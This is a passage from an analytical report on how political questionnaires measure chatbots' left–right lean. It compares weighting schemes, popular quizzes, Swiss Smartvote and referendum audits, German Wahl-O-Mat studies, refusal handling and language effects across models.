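The simplest option is to weight the two axes equally, which is what averaging the two coordinates from the Political Compass site does. The number of statements on each subject partly reflects how many the test's writers happened to think of, so it shouldn't decide how much the subject matters. But equal weighting depends on dividing politics into exactly two parts, and splitting the social axis in two would cut the share of economics from a half to a third. Two parts may also be too few. Research on German voters found that representing all the parties adequately took at least four dimensions.

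Equal weighting also has a statistical drawback, because the economic score is based on so few answers that it would contribute about 72% of the random variation in an average of the two coordinates. An auditor could reduce that variation by adding more economic statements, but the test would then no longer be the Political Compass.

Another approach is to give more weight to the issues that matter more in a country's politics. Pew's 2012 quiz did something close to this, weighting each of its seven economic and five social questions by how strongly the answers correlated with voters' party identification. Economic views were the better guide to party in American politics at the time, so the economic questions together carried about twice as much weight in the overall score as the social ones, or about 1.4 times as much per question on average. Pew described this difference as consistent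 with earlier findings on how the two kinds of values relate to party.

Pew Research Center's *How we placed you* describes a later quiz, based on a March 2016 survey, that weights its questions using logistic regression. The regression estimates how much each question adds to a prediction of a respondent's party once the others are taken into account, so two questions that measure nearly the same thing tend to share the weight instead of counting twice.

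Weights of this kind measure how well an answer predicts someone's party, not how much the public cares about the issue. A question about hospitals would get almost no weight if both parties' supporters agreed on it, even though voters may care deeply about hospitals. An auditor could instead ask people which issues matter most to them, but would then have to decide whose priorities to use. Either way, the weights reflect one electorate at one time. The same chatbot answers could score differently if immigration became more important to American voters, or if the auditor used German weights. Weighting can also make the result more sensitive to which questions the auditor includes, as it did in Walgrave and colleagues' simulations.

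Auditors can report the economic and social scores separately, as the Political Compass site does, instead of deciding how to combine them. This is most useful when a model's economic and social answers lean in different directions. Pew warned users of its quiz that mixed answers like these might place them near the middle overall.

The experiments with assigned roles in *Navigating the digital spectrum* show that a combined figure can be misleading. When asked to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, the largest Gemma model gave left-wing answers to 89% of the economic statements. On the social statements, only 53% of its answers were authoritarian, and the other 47% were libertarian. If social questions make up 70% of the total and libertarian answers count as left, its combined share of left-wing answers is about 59%. The same model scores about 70% without a role, so someone who saw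 only the combined figures would conclude that playing a left-winger had moved it to the right.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the social axis, which treats respect for authority, harsh punishment, traditional morality and racial prejudice as one attitude. In one answer, the Gemma model rejected the statement on racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test scores that answer as libertarian, although a supporter of a one-party socialist state could easily say the same. An auditor who reports the economic and social scores separately avoids weighting one against the other, but still accepts the test's weights for prisons, religion and sex within the social score.

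Two scores are also harder to use than one. A newspaper ranking chatbots, or an official deciding whether a model is neutral enough to buy, will probably combine them, perhaps without realising that this means choosing weights. Auditors can make that choice visible by publishing the score for each axis, the combined score under two or three sets of weights, and the model's answer to every statement. The combined scores will agree for a model whose economic and social answers lean equally far left, but when they differ, readers can see that the verdict depends on the weights.

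## The same models on different questionnaires

Changing the weights of a questionnaire produces a new score from the same answers. Giving the same models a different questionnaire also changes the issues and the statements. In most of these comparisons, the leading chatbots score left of centre on nearly every questionnaire, as Törnberg and Schimmel's six models did. The size of the lean and the models' ranking vary more than its direction.

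Comparing models' results across questionnaires works only if one team tests the models in the same way each time. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier results for GPT-3.5 on the Political Compass Test. One study placed it at about −6 on both axes, and another at about 0 on the economic axis and −4 on the social one. In the first study, ChatGPT had to choose a listed option, while in the second, a different version of GPT-3.5 could write freely.

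### Popular political quizzes

David Rozado has compared more political quizzes than anyone else cited here. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), he gave ChatGPT 15 of them. It scored left of centre on 14 and centrist on the other, the Nolan Test. The 14 matching results are not fully independent, because six of the 15 quizzes come from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those six is the Spanish version of another.

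Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 quizzes to 24 chatbots, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama 2. Each model took each quiz ten times. He used the same procedure for all the quizzes, asking every question in a fresh chat and surrounding it with neutral phrases drawn at random.

The quizzes use different scales, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. The last column of the table shows the models' average distance from the neutral point divided by the standard deviation across the 24 models. A high value means the models consistently fell on the left, either because they were far from the neutral point or because they were close together.

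| Quiz and axis | Average score | Neutral point | Distance to the left, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, economic | −3.69 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz, left–right | −3.19 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Eysenck Political Test, social democratic–conservative | −11.68 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Political Coordinates Test, left–right | −11.43 | 0 | 1.07 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz, economic | 33.25 | 50 | 1.05 |
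| Nolan Test, economic | No significant difference from neutral | 50 | Not significant |

The Nolan Test is again the exception. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, it has an economic axis and a personal one, with 50 as the neutral point. On the personal axis, however, the models averaged 57.4 on the Nolan Test and 70.8 on the World's Smallest Political Quiz. The choice of axes therefore cannot explain the difference, which must come from the questions, the answer options or the scoring. Rozado does not identify the cause and suggests further work on how valid such quizzes are.

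An auditor who had used only the Nolan Test would have called most of these 24 models centrist. None of the other 10 quizzes gave this result. These quizzes can't show how rare it is among all reasonable questionnaires, because Rozado chose them by their Google ranking and academic background, not at random. Popular quizzes may also share features, such as extreme right-wing statements, that shift the scores of moderate answers to the left.

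Two of the quizzes are less open to that objection because they compare answers with parties' positions, so the results do not depend on where a quiz's writers put the centre. On the American edition of iSideWith, the models agreed more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans and the Libertarians. On the British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

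### A popular quiz and an academic survey

Faulborn and colleagues compared a popular quiz with questions from professional researchers. Most of their 89 statements came from the Political Compass Test, and the rest came from the World Values Survey. They gave each statement to 11 models in 30 combinations of wording and lead-in and collected three answers to each combination, for a total of 88,110 answers.

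For each political side, they counted the answers that agreed with its statements (A), disagreed (D) or were neutral (N), and calculated

Bias(side) = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

Total bias = (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2

A negative total means a left lean. Suppose a model agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements, disagrees with 60% and is neutral on the rest. Its bias towards the right is −0.4. If it also agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias towards the left is +0.5, and its total is (−0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.45.

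Because the formula scores the two sides separately, an uneven key does not distort the total. Faulborn and colleagues used the same formula for both sets of statements, so the hidden weights of the Political Compass website can't explain the differences they found.

No model was clearly right of centre on either set of questions. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the quiz than on the survey, and so did both versions of Mistral 7B and the base version of Llama 2 13B on the cultural scale. GPT-4 scored about the same on both. The difference between the two sets was statistically significant for four of the 11 models.

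The two sets also ranked the models differently. Faulborn and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of models and compares the number of pairs in the same order on both lists with the number in opposite orders:

Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Eleven models form 55 pairs. The tau of 0.60 for cultural statements means that about 44 pairs kept their order and 11 switched, if there were no ties. The economic tau of 0.71 corresponds to about eight switches. Some of these switches probably mean little, because the base models all scored close to zero and small errors could reorder them. Even so, an auditor who compared two of these models on cultural statements had roughly a one in five chance of getting the opposite order from the other set of statements.

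Of the two welfare statements that GPT-3.5 accepted, the right-wing one, about people who refuse work, is from the quiz, and the left-wing one, about government provision, is from the survey. If these were the only statements, both biases would be +1 and the total would be (1 − 1) / 2 = 0.

However, GPT-3.5 gave the right-wing answer to the quiz statement in this pair, so other statements must explain why it scored further left on the quiz.

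Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the quiz exaggerates the lean of some models. That assumes the survey is the better measure. There are good reasons to prefer the survey, since its designers documented and tested their questions and, unlike the quiz, it has no question about astrology. But we can't tell from the scores alone which is closer to the truth, because no independent measure of GPT-3.5's politics exists.

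All 11 models are now old. The newest OpenAI models are GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores aren't reliable evidence about current chatbots. The methodological point still holds, because the same models, prompts and formula produced significantly different results with two plausible sets of statements.

### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used much newer models and found a larger disagreement. He compared answers to the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, with votes on real Swiss referenda.

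Smartvote's 2023 questionnaire has 75 questions, for example whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Respondents choose between yes, rather yes, rather no and no, which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler put the questions to 72 models in German, together with Smartvote's arguments for and against, and kept 66 models for analysis. He compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council to the same questionnaire. The council members' six parties, from left to right, are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the FDP (liberals) and the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

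He measured agreement as

Agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

If a party answers "yes" and a model answers "rather yes", the difference is 25 and the agreement on that question is about 94. "Rather yes" and "rather no" are 50 apart, which gives an agreement of 75, and agreement falls to zero only when one answer is "yes" and the other is "no".

All 66 models fell within a narrow area to the left of the parliament's average. They leaned significantly left in nine of the 13 policy categories that Barmettler tested, but showed no significant lean on democracy and media, security, foreign policy, or ethics. A questionnaire limited to those four categories would probably have shown little or no lean, although the lack of a significant result does not prove that the models were neutral on them.

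Barmettler left out eight questions that ask respondents to distribute a budget, because their format did not suit his analysis. He notes that this removed some of the fiscal questions that often divide left and right most sharply. The eight questions make up 11% of the questionnaire, so including them could change the size of a lean but would be unlikely to reverse a clear one. On a scale from −1 to +1, a model that scored −0.30 on the other 67 questions would score between −0.37 and −0.16 on all 75, however it answered the budget questions.

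For the second test he collected 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects such as taxation, healthcare, immigration and energy. He gave nine leading models the official information booklets and told them to answer only yes or no. His main results use the short German summary from each booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of these questions, which left eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A. He compared these models' answers with the parties' official recommendations.

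| Result for the eight models | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation (rho) between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the Centre | +4 points | −22 points |

A rho of −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right, and +1 that it rose with every step. On the referenda, rho would be near zero if agreement peaked at the centre, but also if it followed no pattern, so the evidence for a peak comes from the party-by-party figures. Five of the eight models moved from agreeing most with the Social Democrats or the Greens to agreeing most with the Centre. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

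The change in rho between the two tests has a p-value of 0.008. This is the lowest value the significance test can give with eight models, and it means all eight moved in the same direction.

A model's place on Smartvote did not predict its direction on the referenda either. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), and Barmettler concludes that the two are decoupled. Eight models are too few to establish that, because the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.6, which includes a fairly strong positive relationship. The models' positions on Smartvote were also very close together, and such small differences are hard to reproduce on any second test.

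The paper's title also draws a sharper contrast than the Smartvote results support; the shift was from centre-left to centre. On average, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties, but their average position on Barmettler's map of the parliament was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. For more than half of the 66 models, agreement did not fall steadily from left to right, most often because they agreed most with the Green Liberals.

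### Why the two Swiss tests differ

Barmettler favors the explanation that models accept progressive principles in the abstract but answer more cautiously when asked about a specific bill with costs. His design can't isolate this effect because several other things changed at the same time.

The referenda and the questionnaire covered different issues, since he did not match their subjects. The answer scale shrank from four options to two, so a model that would have answered "rather yes" had to choose yes or no. The reference point changed from the answers of elected members to the recommendations of party organisations. The two sets of questions may also be about equally concrete. The Smartvote question on a minimum wage of 4,000 francs already describes a specific policy, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments on both sides, while the short referendum summaries did not.

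Barmettler argues that a two-option scale lowers agreement overall but cannot reverse its direction from left to right. This is a reasonable argument that the scale is not the only cause, but the scale and the different issues could still have a combined effect. He accepts that he cannot fully separate scale effects from real changes in the models' answers.

Part of the shift may come from a reluctance to approve change. Grok accepted only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral only eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates (91% and 94% for Grok, 78% and 88% for Mistral). According to Barmettler, left-wing parties disproportionately favour change, so a model that habitually votes no will disagree with them more often. For example, a model that rejected all 48 proposals regardless of their content would agree on 38% of votes with a party that recommended 30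 of them and on 58% with a party that recommended 20, so it would appear closer to the second party.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other six models accepted between 45% and 65% of the proposals, and they also shifted.

Another possible explanation is where the dividing lines fall. If most Smartvote questions divide people close to the centre, a model slightly left of centre will side with the left on nearly all of them. If many ballot proposals are more ambitious, with dividing lines far to the left or right, the same model will reject proposals from both wings and vote with the centre parties. One consistent position would then produce both of Barmettler's results. He did not estimate the dividing lines, so this explanation remains untested.

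The models may also have remembered the outcomes of the votes. GPT-5.4 matched the national result in 47 of the 48 referenda. Memory could explain some of the shift between parties, although Barmettler argues that it could not. A model that reproduced every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, and the centre parties probably win more often than those on either wing. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release. But only two models, Command A and Llama, had as many as eight such votes, so he could easily have missed a real drop.

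A better test would present each referendum twice, once with its booklet and a yes-or-no answer and once as a Smartvote-style question with four options, so that only the presentation changed. Until someone does this, the results are good evidence that two sets of Swiss political questions can place the same models differently, but weak evidence about why.

Other researchers have also not yet confirmed the work. In his own summary, *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) describes it as a preprint by an independent researcher. He has published the code and data, so others can check the analysis without repeating the 5,094 referendum queries.

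### The same referenda in four languages

The booklets exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler could therefore change the language while keeping the issues the same. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Claude on 94%, Llama on 58% and Mistral on 50%.

Mistral accepted 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers, because the model refused 42% of the questions, and it would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as no. Mistral's tendency to reject proposals was mainly limited to German and French, so a different choice of language could have changed its agreement with every party. Llama's acceptance rate also varied by language, from 65% in German to 94% in Italian.

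These changes did not correlate significantly with the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (correlation −0.23), though a test on 48 votes could easily miss a weak relationship. Barmettler concludes that the models process the languages differently and do not imitate the voters who speak them.

### Refusals and lost coverage

Two questionnaires can also give different results because a model skips different questions on each. If a model refuses more often on some issues than on others, the issues it does answer gain influence. An issue's effective share of the score is

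Effective share = (share × answer rate) / sum of (share × answer rate) over all issues

Suppose half of an audit's questions are economic and half are social. A model answers 90% of the economic questions, with an average stance of −0.2, and 30% of the social ones, with an average stance of −0.6. Economic questions make up half of the audit but 75% of the model's answers, so its score depends on how the auditor treats unanswered questions.

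| Treatment of refusals | Lean score |
|---|---|
| The model answers everything, with the same average stances | −0.40 |
| The auditor leaves refusals out | −0.30 |
| The auditor counts refusals as the midpoint | −0.18 |

Counting refusals as the midpoint more than halves the lean in this example. Replacing each refusal with a random answer would have the same effect on average but would add noise.

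Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the 75 Smartvote questions, which left about 12 answers. On the referenda, it refused 98% of the time when given the short German summaries and 54% with the Romansh summaries, but only 13% with the full booklet, which includes the arguments on both sides. An auditor could therefore score Gemini on about one vote or on more than 40, depending on how much of the booklet the prompt included.

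More context did not make every model more willing to answer. Grok refused fewer than 9% of the short German summaries. When the questions came with more information, it refused between 22% and 27% of the German ones and between 50% and 73% of the French ones.

Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models from the Smartvote results because each had refused more than a quarter of the questions. The cluster of 66 left-leaning models therefore leaves out the models least willing to answer, which may matter because models that avoid taking sides are more likely to be excluded. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test because it tended to give both sides. A similar reluctance to choose probably kept it out of Barmettler's sample.

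For the models he kept, Barmettler replaced missing answers with the midpoint. When he substituted each of the four available answers instead, the models remained significantly to the left of the parliament's average every time.

Another approach is to repeat a question until the model gives a valid answer. In his 2024 tests, Rozado asked up to ten times. On average, 11% of the chatbots' responses were invalid, and GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 33%. A model that refused a third of the time at random would almost never refuse ten times in a row, so a question would stay blank only if the model refused it persistently. Repeating questions gets more of the questionnaire answered, but it also records answers that an ordinary user who asks once might never see.

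Rozado handled refusals differently in 2023. When the January version of ChatGPT did not answer some questions in the Pew quiz, he used answers from a December version, so one of his 15 results came from a slightly different model.

### Direction, size and ranking

The direction of the lean is the most consistent finding across questionnaires. Most chatbots scored left of centre on nearly all of Rozado's quizzes, as did most of the chat-trained models in Faulborn and colleagues' work and all 66 models on Smartvote. The clear exceptions are the Nolan Test and the Swiss referenda, where the models scored near the centre, not on the right.

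Methods that don't use a questionnaire mostly find the same lean. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined three quizzes with three analyses of longer texts. He compared the models' wording with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had GPT-4o mini label the models' policy recommendations, and measured how positively the models described 290 public figures. All the chatbots used language closer to that of the Democrats and wrote recommendations that GPT-4o mini labelled as mostly left-leaning. These results make it less likely that the quiz statements alone produce the lean. However, Rozado still had to choose which policies to ask about, among them Social Security, immigration and gun rights.

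Base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but slightly to the left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that the models' often incoherent answers may have hidden a mild lean in the quiz results.

The size of the lean is much harder to compare. A score of −3.69 on the Political Compass Test and 90% agreement with a Swiss party have no common unit. Dividing scores by the variation between models, as in the comparison of quizzes above, gives a common unit, but the result then depends on how similar the models' scores are as well as how far they lean. When researchers such as Faulborn and colleagues scored two sets of statements on one scale, the size of the lean changed significantly for some models and hardly at all for others. An auditor therefore can't correct for the choice of questionnaire by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

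Rankings depend on the questionnaire too, especially between models with similar scores. Rozado rescaled the results of his four methods to a common spread, then averaged them to rank 20 chatbots. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, and its Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the most. He warns that a different mixture of methods might produce a different order.

The results for Grok vary even more. In *New results of state of the art LLMs*, Rozado reports that newer models still leaned left on four quizzes and that Grok 3 was closest to the centre on average. According to a Bangkok Post column, Grok 3 was closest on all but one of the quizzes and landed slightly on the conservative side of the Eysenck test. Yet the Americans in Hall's survey of models released by late summer 2025 saw the strongest left slant in Grok. The two studies may have used different versions of Grok, so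 the difference in method may not explain the whole reversal.

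## Questions from other countries and translated questions

An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot leans in German or Brazilian politics can translate an American questionnaire or use questions written in that country. A translated questionnaire covers the same issues as the original, while using local questions changes the issues and often the reference point.

### Translated words, transplanted issues and local questions

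The proposal that the European Union should be allowed to levy its own taxes means the same thing in German and English, so an auditor can put both versions to a chatbot and attribute a consistent difference in its answers to the language. But with some words, a literal translation could change which group a question is about. In the United States a "liberal" is on the left, while in Germany the word usually suggests support for free markets and civil liberties.

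Translating a question well doesn't make its issue relevant in another country. The American parties are sharply divided over publicly funded health care, but in many countries that already have it, the main conservative parties accept the principle and argue about costs and waiting times. Other issues are purely local. Brussels Signal (2024) describes a test of ChatGPT on questions written for state elections in Saxony and Thuringia, including whether to close a particular regional airport. The answer might help show where a voter in Saxony stands politically, but not a voter in Texas.

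An auditor who translates an American quiz into Spanish learns how the language affects a chatbot's answers, but the score still places the chatbot in American rather than Mexican politics. A country's own questions avoid this problem because they cover disputes that its voters recognise, such as whether Germany should raise its minimum wage to 15 euros by 2026.

### Why a key may fail abroad

An answer that separates left-wing from right-wing voters in one country may barely separate them in another. The figures in this example are invented, and each country has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing voters.

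| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters who support public health insurance | 85% | 95% |
| Right-wing voters who support it | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that a supporter is left-wing | 74% | 54% |

In country A, supporting public health insurance is fairly good evidence of left-wing views. In country B, it predicts them little better than chance, but a scoring key written in country A would still count it as a left-wing answer. If a questionnaire contained many such items, a typical conservative from country B would score left of centre, and so would a chatbot that gave the same answers.

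Some questions don't fit a left–right scoring key. In Germany, the right-wing AfD and the BSW, a party founded by former members of the Left Party, both oppose military aid to Ukraine, while most parties between them support it. Opposing the aid is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is left or right of centre.

The midpoint of a scale has the same weakness. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns that a mainstream position in one political culture may have quite different coordinates on the Political Compass in another. Comparing a chatbot with a country's own parties or voters avoids both problems, if someone has collected their answers.

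### How Germany's Wahl-O-Mat chooses its statements

The Wahl-O-Mat is Germany's best-known voting advice application. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, or bpb, has published editions for federal, state and European elections since 2002. According to Basic Thinking (2025), people have used it more than 130 million times.

Young voters draft the statements with help from political scientists, education researchers and statisticians, drawing on current debates and the parties' programmes. According to *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the agency that designed the tool, the editors then send 80 to 100 statements to the parties. Political scientists check the replies and ask a party to revise an answer if they find a discrepancy. At a second workshop, the editors cut the list to 38, looking for statements that matter in the campaign, differ in subject and divide the parties.

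Every party admitted to an election has been able to take part in the Wahl-O-Mat since 2009, according to a history of the tool by bpb, and all 29 did so for the 2025 federal election. The parties choose "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can add a short justification. The published positions come only from the parties themselves (bpb, *Wahl-O-Mat geht online*, 2021).

Users answer the same statements. With "agree" coded as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "disagree" as 2, their agreement with a party is

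Agreement = average of (1 − |party's answer − user's answer| / 2)

Identical answers earn a full point, opposite answers earn nothing, and a neutral answer earns half a point if the party took a side. Users can skip a statement, which removes it from the calculation, or double its weight (bpb, *Rechenmodell*, 2022).

The editors see the parties' answers before making the final choice, so they can favour proposals on which the parties disagree. They are unlikely to keep a proposal that almost every party accepts, however much it matters to voters, and the tool tends to show the parties further apart than other methods do. As with the most partisan Pew questions, this makes a chatbot's lean easier to detect but provides little information about its views on issues where the parties agree.

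Several small parties among the 29 that answer could provide the disagreement, so it need not be between left and right or between large parties. The statements are also demands, such as Marschall and Schrenk's example of a call for lower value added tax. A chatbot that tends not to approve change, as two models seemed to do in the Swiss referenda, would reject many of these demands whichever side they came from.

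### Audits with German statements

By 2023, researchers were testing ChatGPT with Dutch and German political questionnaires. Leiden University (2023) reported that ChatGPT scored as left-wing on a Dutch test. Stephan Raaijmakers, a professor there, attributed this partly to the model's training data.

In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) gave five open models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for that year's European election. They presented each statement once, in German and in English, and required a one-word answer. They then entered the answers in the Wahl-O-Mat and recorded each model's agreement with the 14 German parties in the European Parliament.

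Llama 3 70B had the clearest lean. In German it agreed 88% with the Greens, 79% with the Left Party and 21% with the AfD. In English it agreed 87% with the Greens and 17% with the AfD. The smaller models mostly had less clear preferences, and Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so often in English that the researchers could not calculate its agreement with the parties.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the statements for the February 2025 federal election. They reduced the results to one number by placing the five main parties of the new parliament on a line: the Left Party at −1, the Social Democrats (SPD) at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) at +0.5 and the AfD at +1. They shared out the seats of an imaginary parliament in proportion to a model's agreement with each party, and calculated

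Lean score = sum of (party's position × its seats) / all seats

Every model scored on the left. The average distance from zero was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the larger ones. The same trend appears on the Political Compass Test, and in both cases some of it may arise because small models answer less consistently. The evidence is also limited because the two largest models both belong to Meta's Llama family.

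Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, gave the same 38 statements to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama 70B. They asked about each statement five times and applied the official formula, including double weights for some statements. Their results for the seven largest parties in the polls were as follows.

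| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (Llama 70B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 80% | 85% | 74% | 79% |
| SPD | 75% | 86% | 68% | 77% |
| Left Party | 81% | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| BSW | 65% | 67% | 57% | 63% |
| CDU/CSU | 48% | 45% | 49% | 47% |
| FDP (free-market liberals) | 41% | 44% | 52% | 45% |
| AfD | 27% | 25% | 32% | 28% |

A model that chose among the three answers at random would agree about 50% with a party that always took a side. The three models therefore agreed with the CDU/CSU and the FDP about as often as a random model would, and systematically disagreed with the AfD. Their levels of agreement with the Greens, the SPD and the Left Party are too close to rank these parties. GPT-4o's agreement with the Left Party had a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points over the five runs.

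These audits add to the evidence that the left lean is not limited to American questions, but they are not fully independent, because they use two editions of the same tool and two of the three teams share members. Dormuth and colleagues also sometimes had to tell GPT-4o to behave like a human before it would answer, and they had to give DeepSeek V3 the role of a voter. These instructions might have affected the answers.

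### How the number of parties affects the score

Rettenberger and colleagues also distributed the 720 seats of the European Parliament in proportion to the models' average agreement with each German party, then added up the seats for each parliamentary group. Five of the 14 parties belonged to the group of Greens and regionalists, so that group would get a large share even if the models agreed equally with every party. The middle column of the table shows the seats each group would get in that case. It leaves out members without a group.

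| Parliamentary group | German parties | Seats with equal agreement | Seats reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens and regionalists | 5 | 257 | 280 |
| Christian Democrats and allies | 3 | 154 | 128 |
| Liberals and centrists | 2 | 103 | 95 |
| Left | 1 | 51 | 61 |
| Social Democrats | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Far right (AfD) | 1 | 51 | 29 |

Only 23 of the green group's 280 seats come from above-average agreement, so the total exaggerates the models' preference for the group. The AfD's 29 seats are better evidence of a lean, because the models' low agreement with the party left it more than two-fifths below its equal share.

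The same problem affects Exler and colleagues' score. The next table applies their formula to the average agreement that Dormuth and colleagues found, without rounding to whole seats. Negative scores are on the left.

| Parties counted | Score with equal agreement | Score with the average agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| The five parties, with the Greens at 0 | 0% | −20% |
| The five parties, with the Greens at −0.5 | −10% | −33% |
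| The five parties, with the Greens at 0, plus the FDP at +0.5 | +8% | −11% |

Exler and colleagues placed parties by their seating order in parliament, so they count agreement with the Greens as centrist even though they describe the party as centre-left. Moving the Greens to the SPD's position would increase the lean from 20% to 33%. Their rule also left out the FDP, which lost all its seats in the 2025 election. If the FDP had kept its seats, the measured lean would have been 11% with the same chatbot answers.

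Exler and colleagues calculate that the parliament German voters elected lies to the right of zero on this scale, so a score of zero does not represent the German public either. A 20% lean is not necessarily mild, because parties share many positions. Even someone who agreed with the Left Party on every statement would partly agree with the other parties and score well short of −100%. Publishing the agreement with each party, as Dormuth and colleagues did, lets readers see the preferences without relying on any of these choices.

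### What translation changes

In Exler and colleagues' test, the average lean was 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Individual models' lean differed between the two languages by 3.5 percentage points on average, but not all in the same direction. The largest reported difference was in Llama 2 7B, which leaned 6.8 points further left in English.

Neutral answers may explain some of this. The American model S1 chose "neutral" for 21 of the 38 statements in German and for none in English. A neutral answer earns half a point with every party that took a side, which pulls the lean score towards zero. Exler and colleagues argue that the shift reflects a political preference that depends on the language. But a model with the same preferences in both languages would also show a smaller lean in German if it answered "neutral" more often there. In the 2024 audit, neutral answers were more common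 in English, so neither language consistently produces more of them.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a broader test, in which eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models answered the Political Compass statements in 14 languages. Language was among the strongest influences on the scores, typically shifting them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to +10. Reversing one average economic answer from one extreme to the other has a larger effect. The shifts did not depend in any simple way on how widely a language is used. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did.

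The researchers interpret these shifts as measurement drift, meaning that translation and the models' handling of each language move the score slightly without changing the model's political views. Their main evidence is that assigned roles stayed in the same relative positions. In every language, for example, a model playing a left-wing libertarian remained closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one.

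The small size of the shifts fits this interpretation. The stable order of the roles supports it only weakly, because a model that had adapted its own views to each country would probably still put a libertarian left-winger to the left of an authoritarian right-winger. A stronger test would compare the shifts with differences in opinion between speakers of the languages. Barmettler did this for German-speaking and French-speaking cantons in Switzerland and found no significant relationship.

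### American and Chinese issues in two languages

Language matters much more on some issues than on others. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 on 30 issues related to the United States and 30 related to China. The issues came from 13,374 news articles grouped by topic. Each issue appeared in 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings and in two languages.

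Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the published results.

| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
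| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On the China issues, all four models were much more favourable in Chinese than in English, by 17 to 43 points. On the US issues, language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The two American models wrote more favourable texts than critical ones in both languages, and the two Chinese models did the reverse.

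Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and model origin for each issue with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. Language had the larger effect on average (0.066 against 0.056). It mattered most for subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's response to COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. The model's origin mattered more for the United States' economic policy, influence in Latin America and handling of natural disasters. Because the study had only two models from each country, differences in size or training could account for some of the apparent effect of origin.

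The choice of issues also affects the totals. The researchers took the China issues from American news and the US issues from Chinese news, so each list mostly covers subjects that interest the other country's press. The China list includes Tibet, cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, but a list from Chinese domestic news might have had more on schools, pensions or housing. A different list could have made the English texts less critical and the language effect smaller.

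These results are also hard to interpret as support for a country. The US list includes the strengthening of ties between China and Russia against the United States, so a text that favours those ties is unfavourable to America. The results do not show a left or right lean either, since American conservatives and progressives may both condemn China's treatment of Uyghurs.

### Whether the lean recurs with local questions

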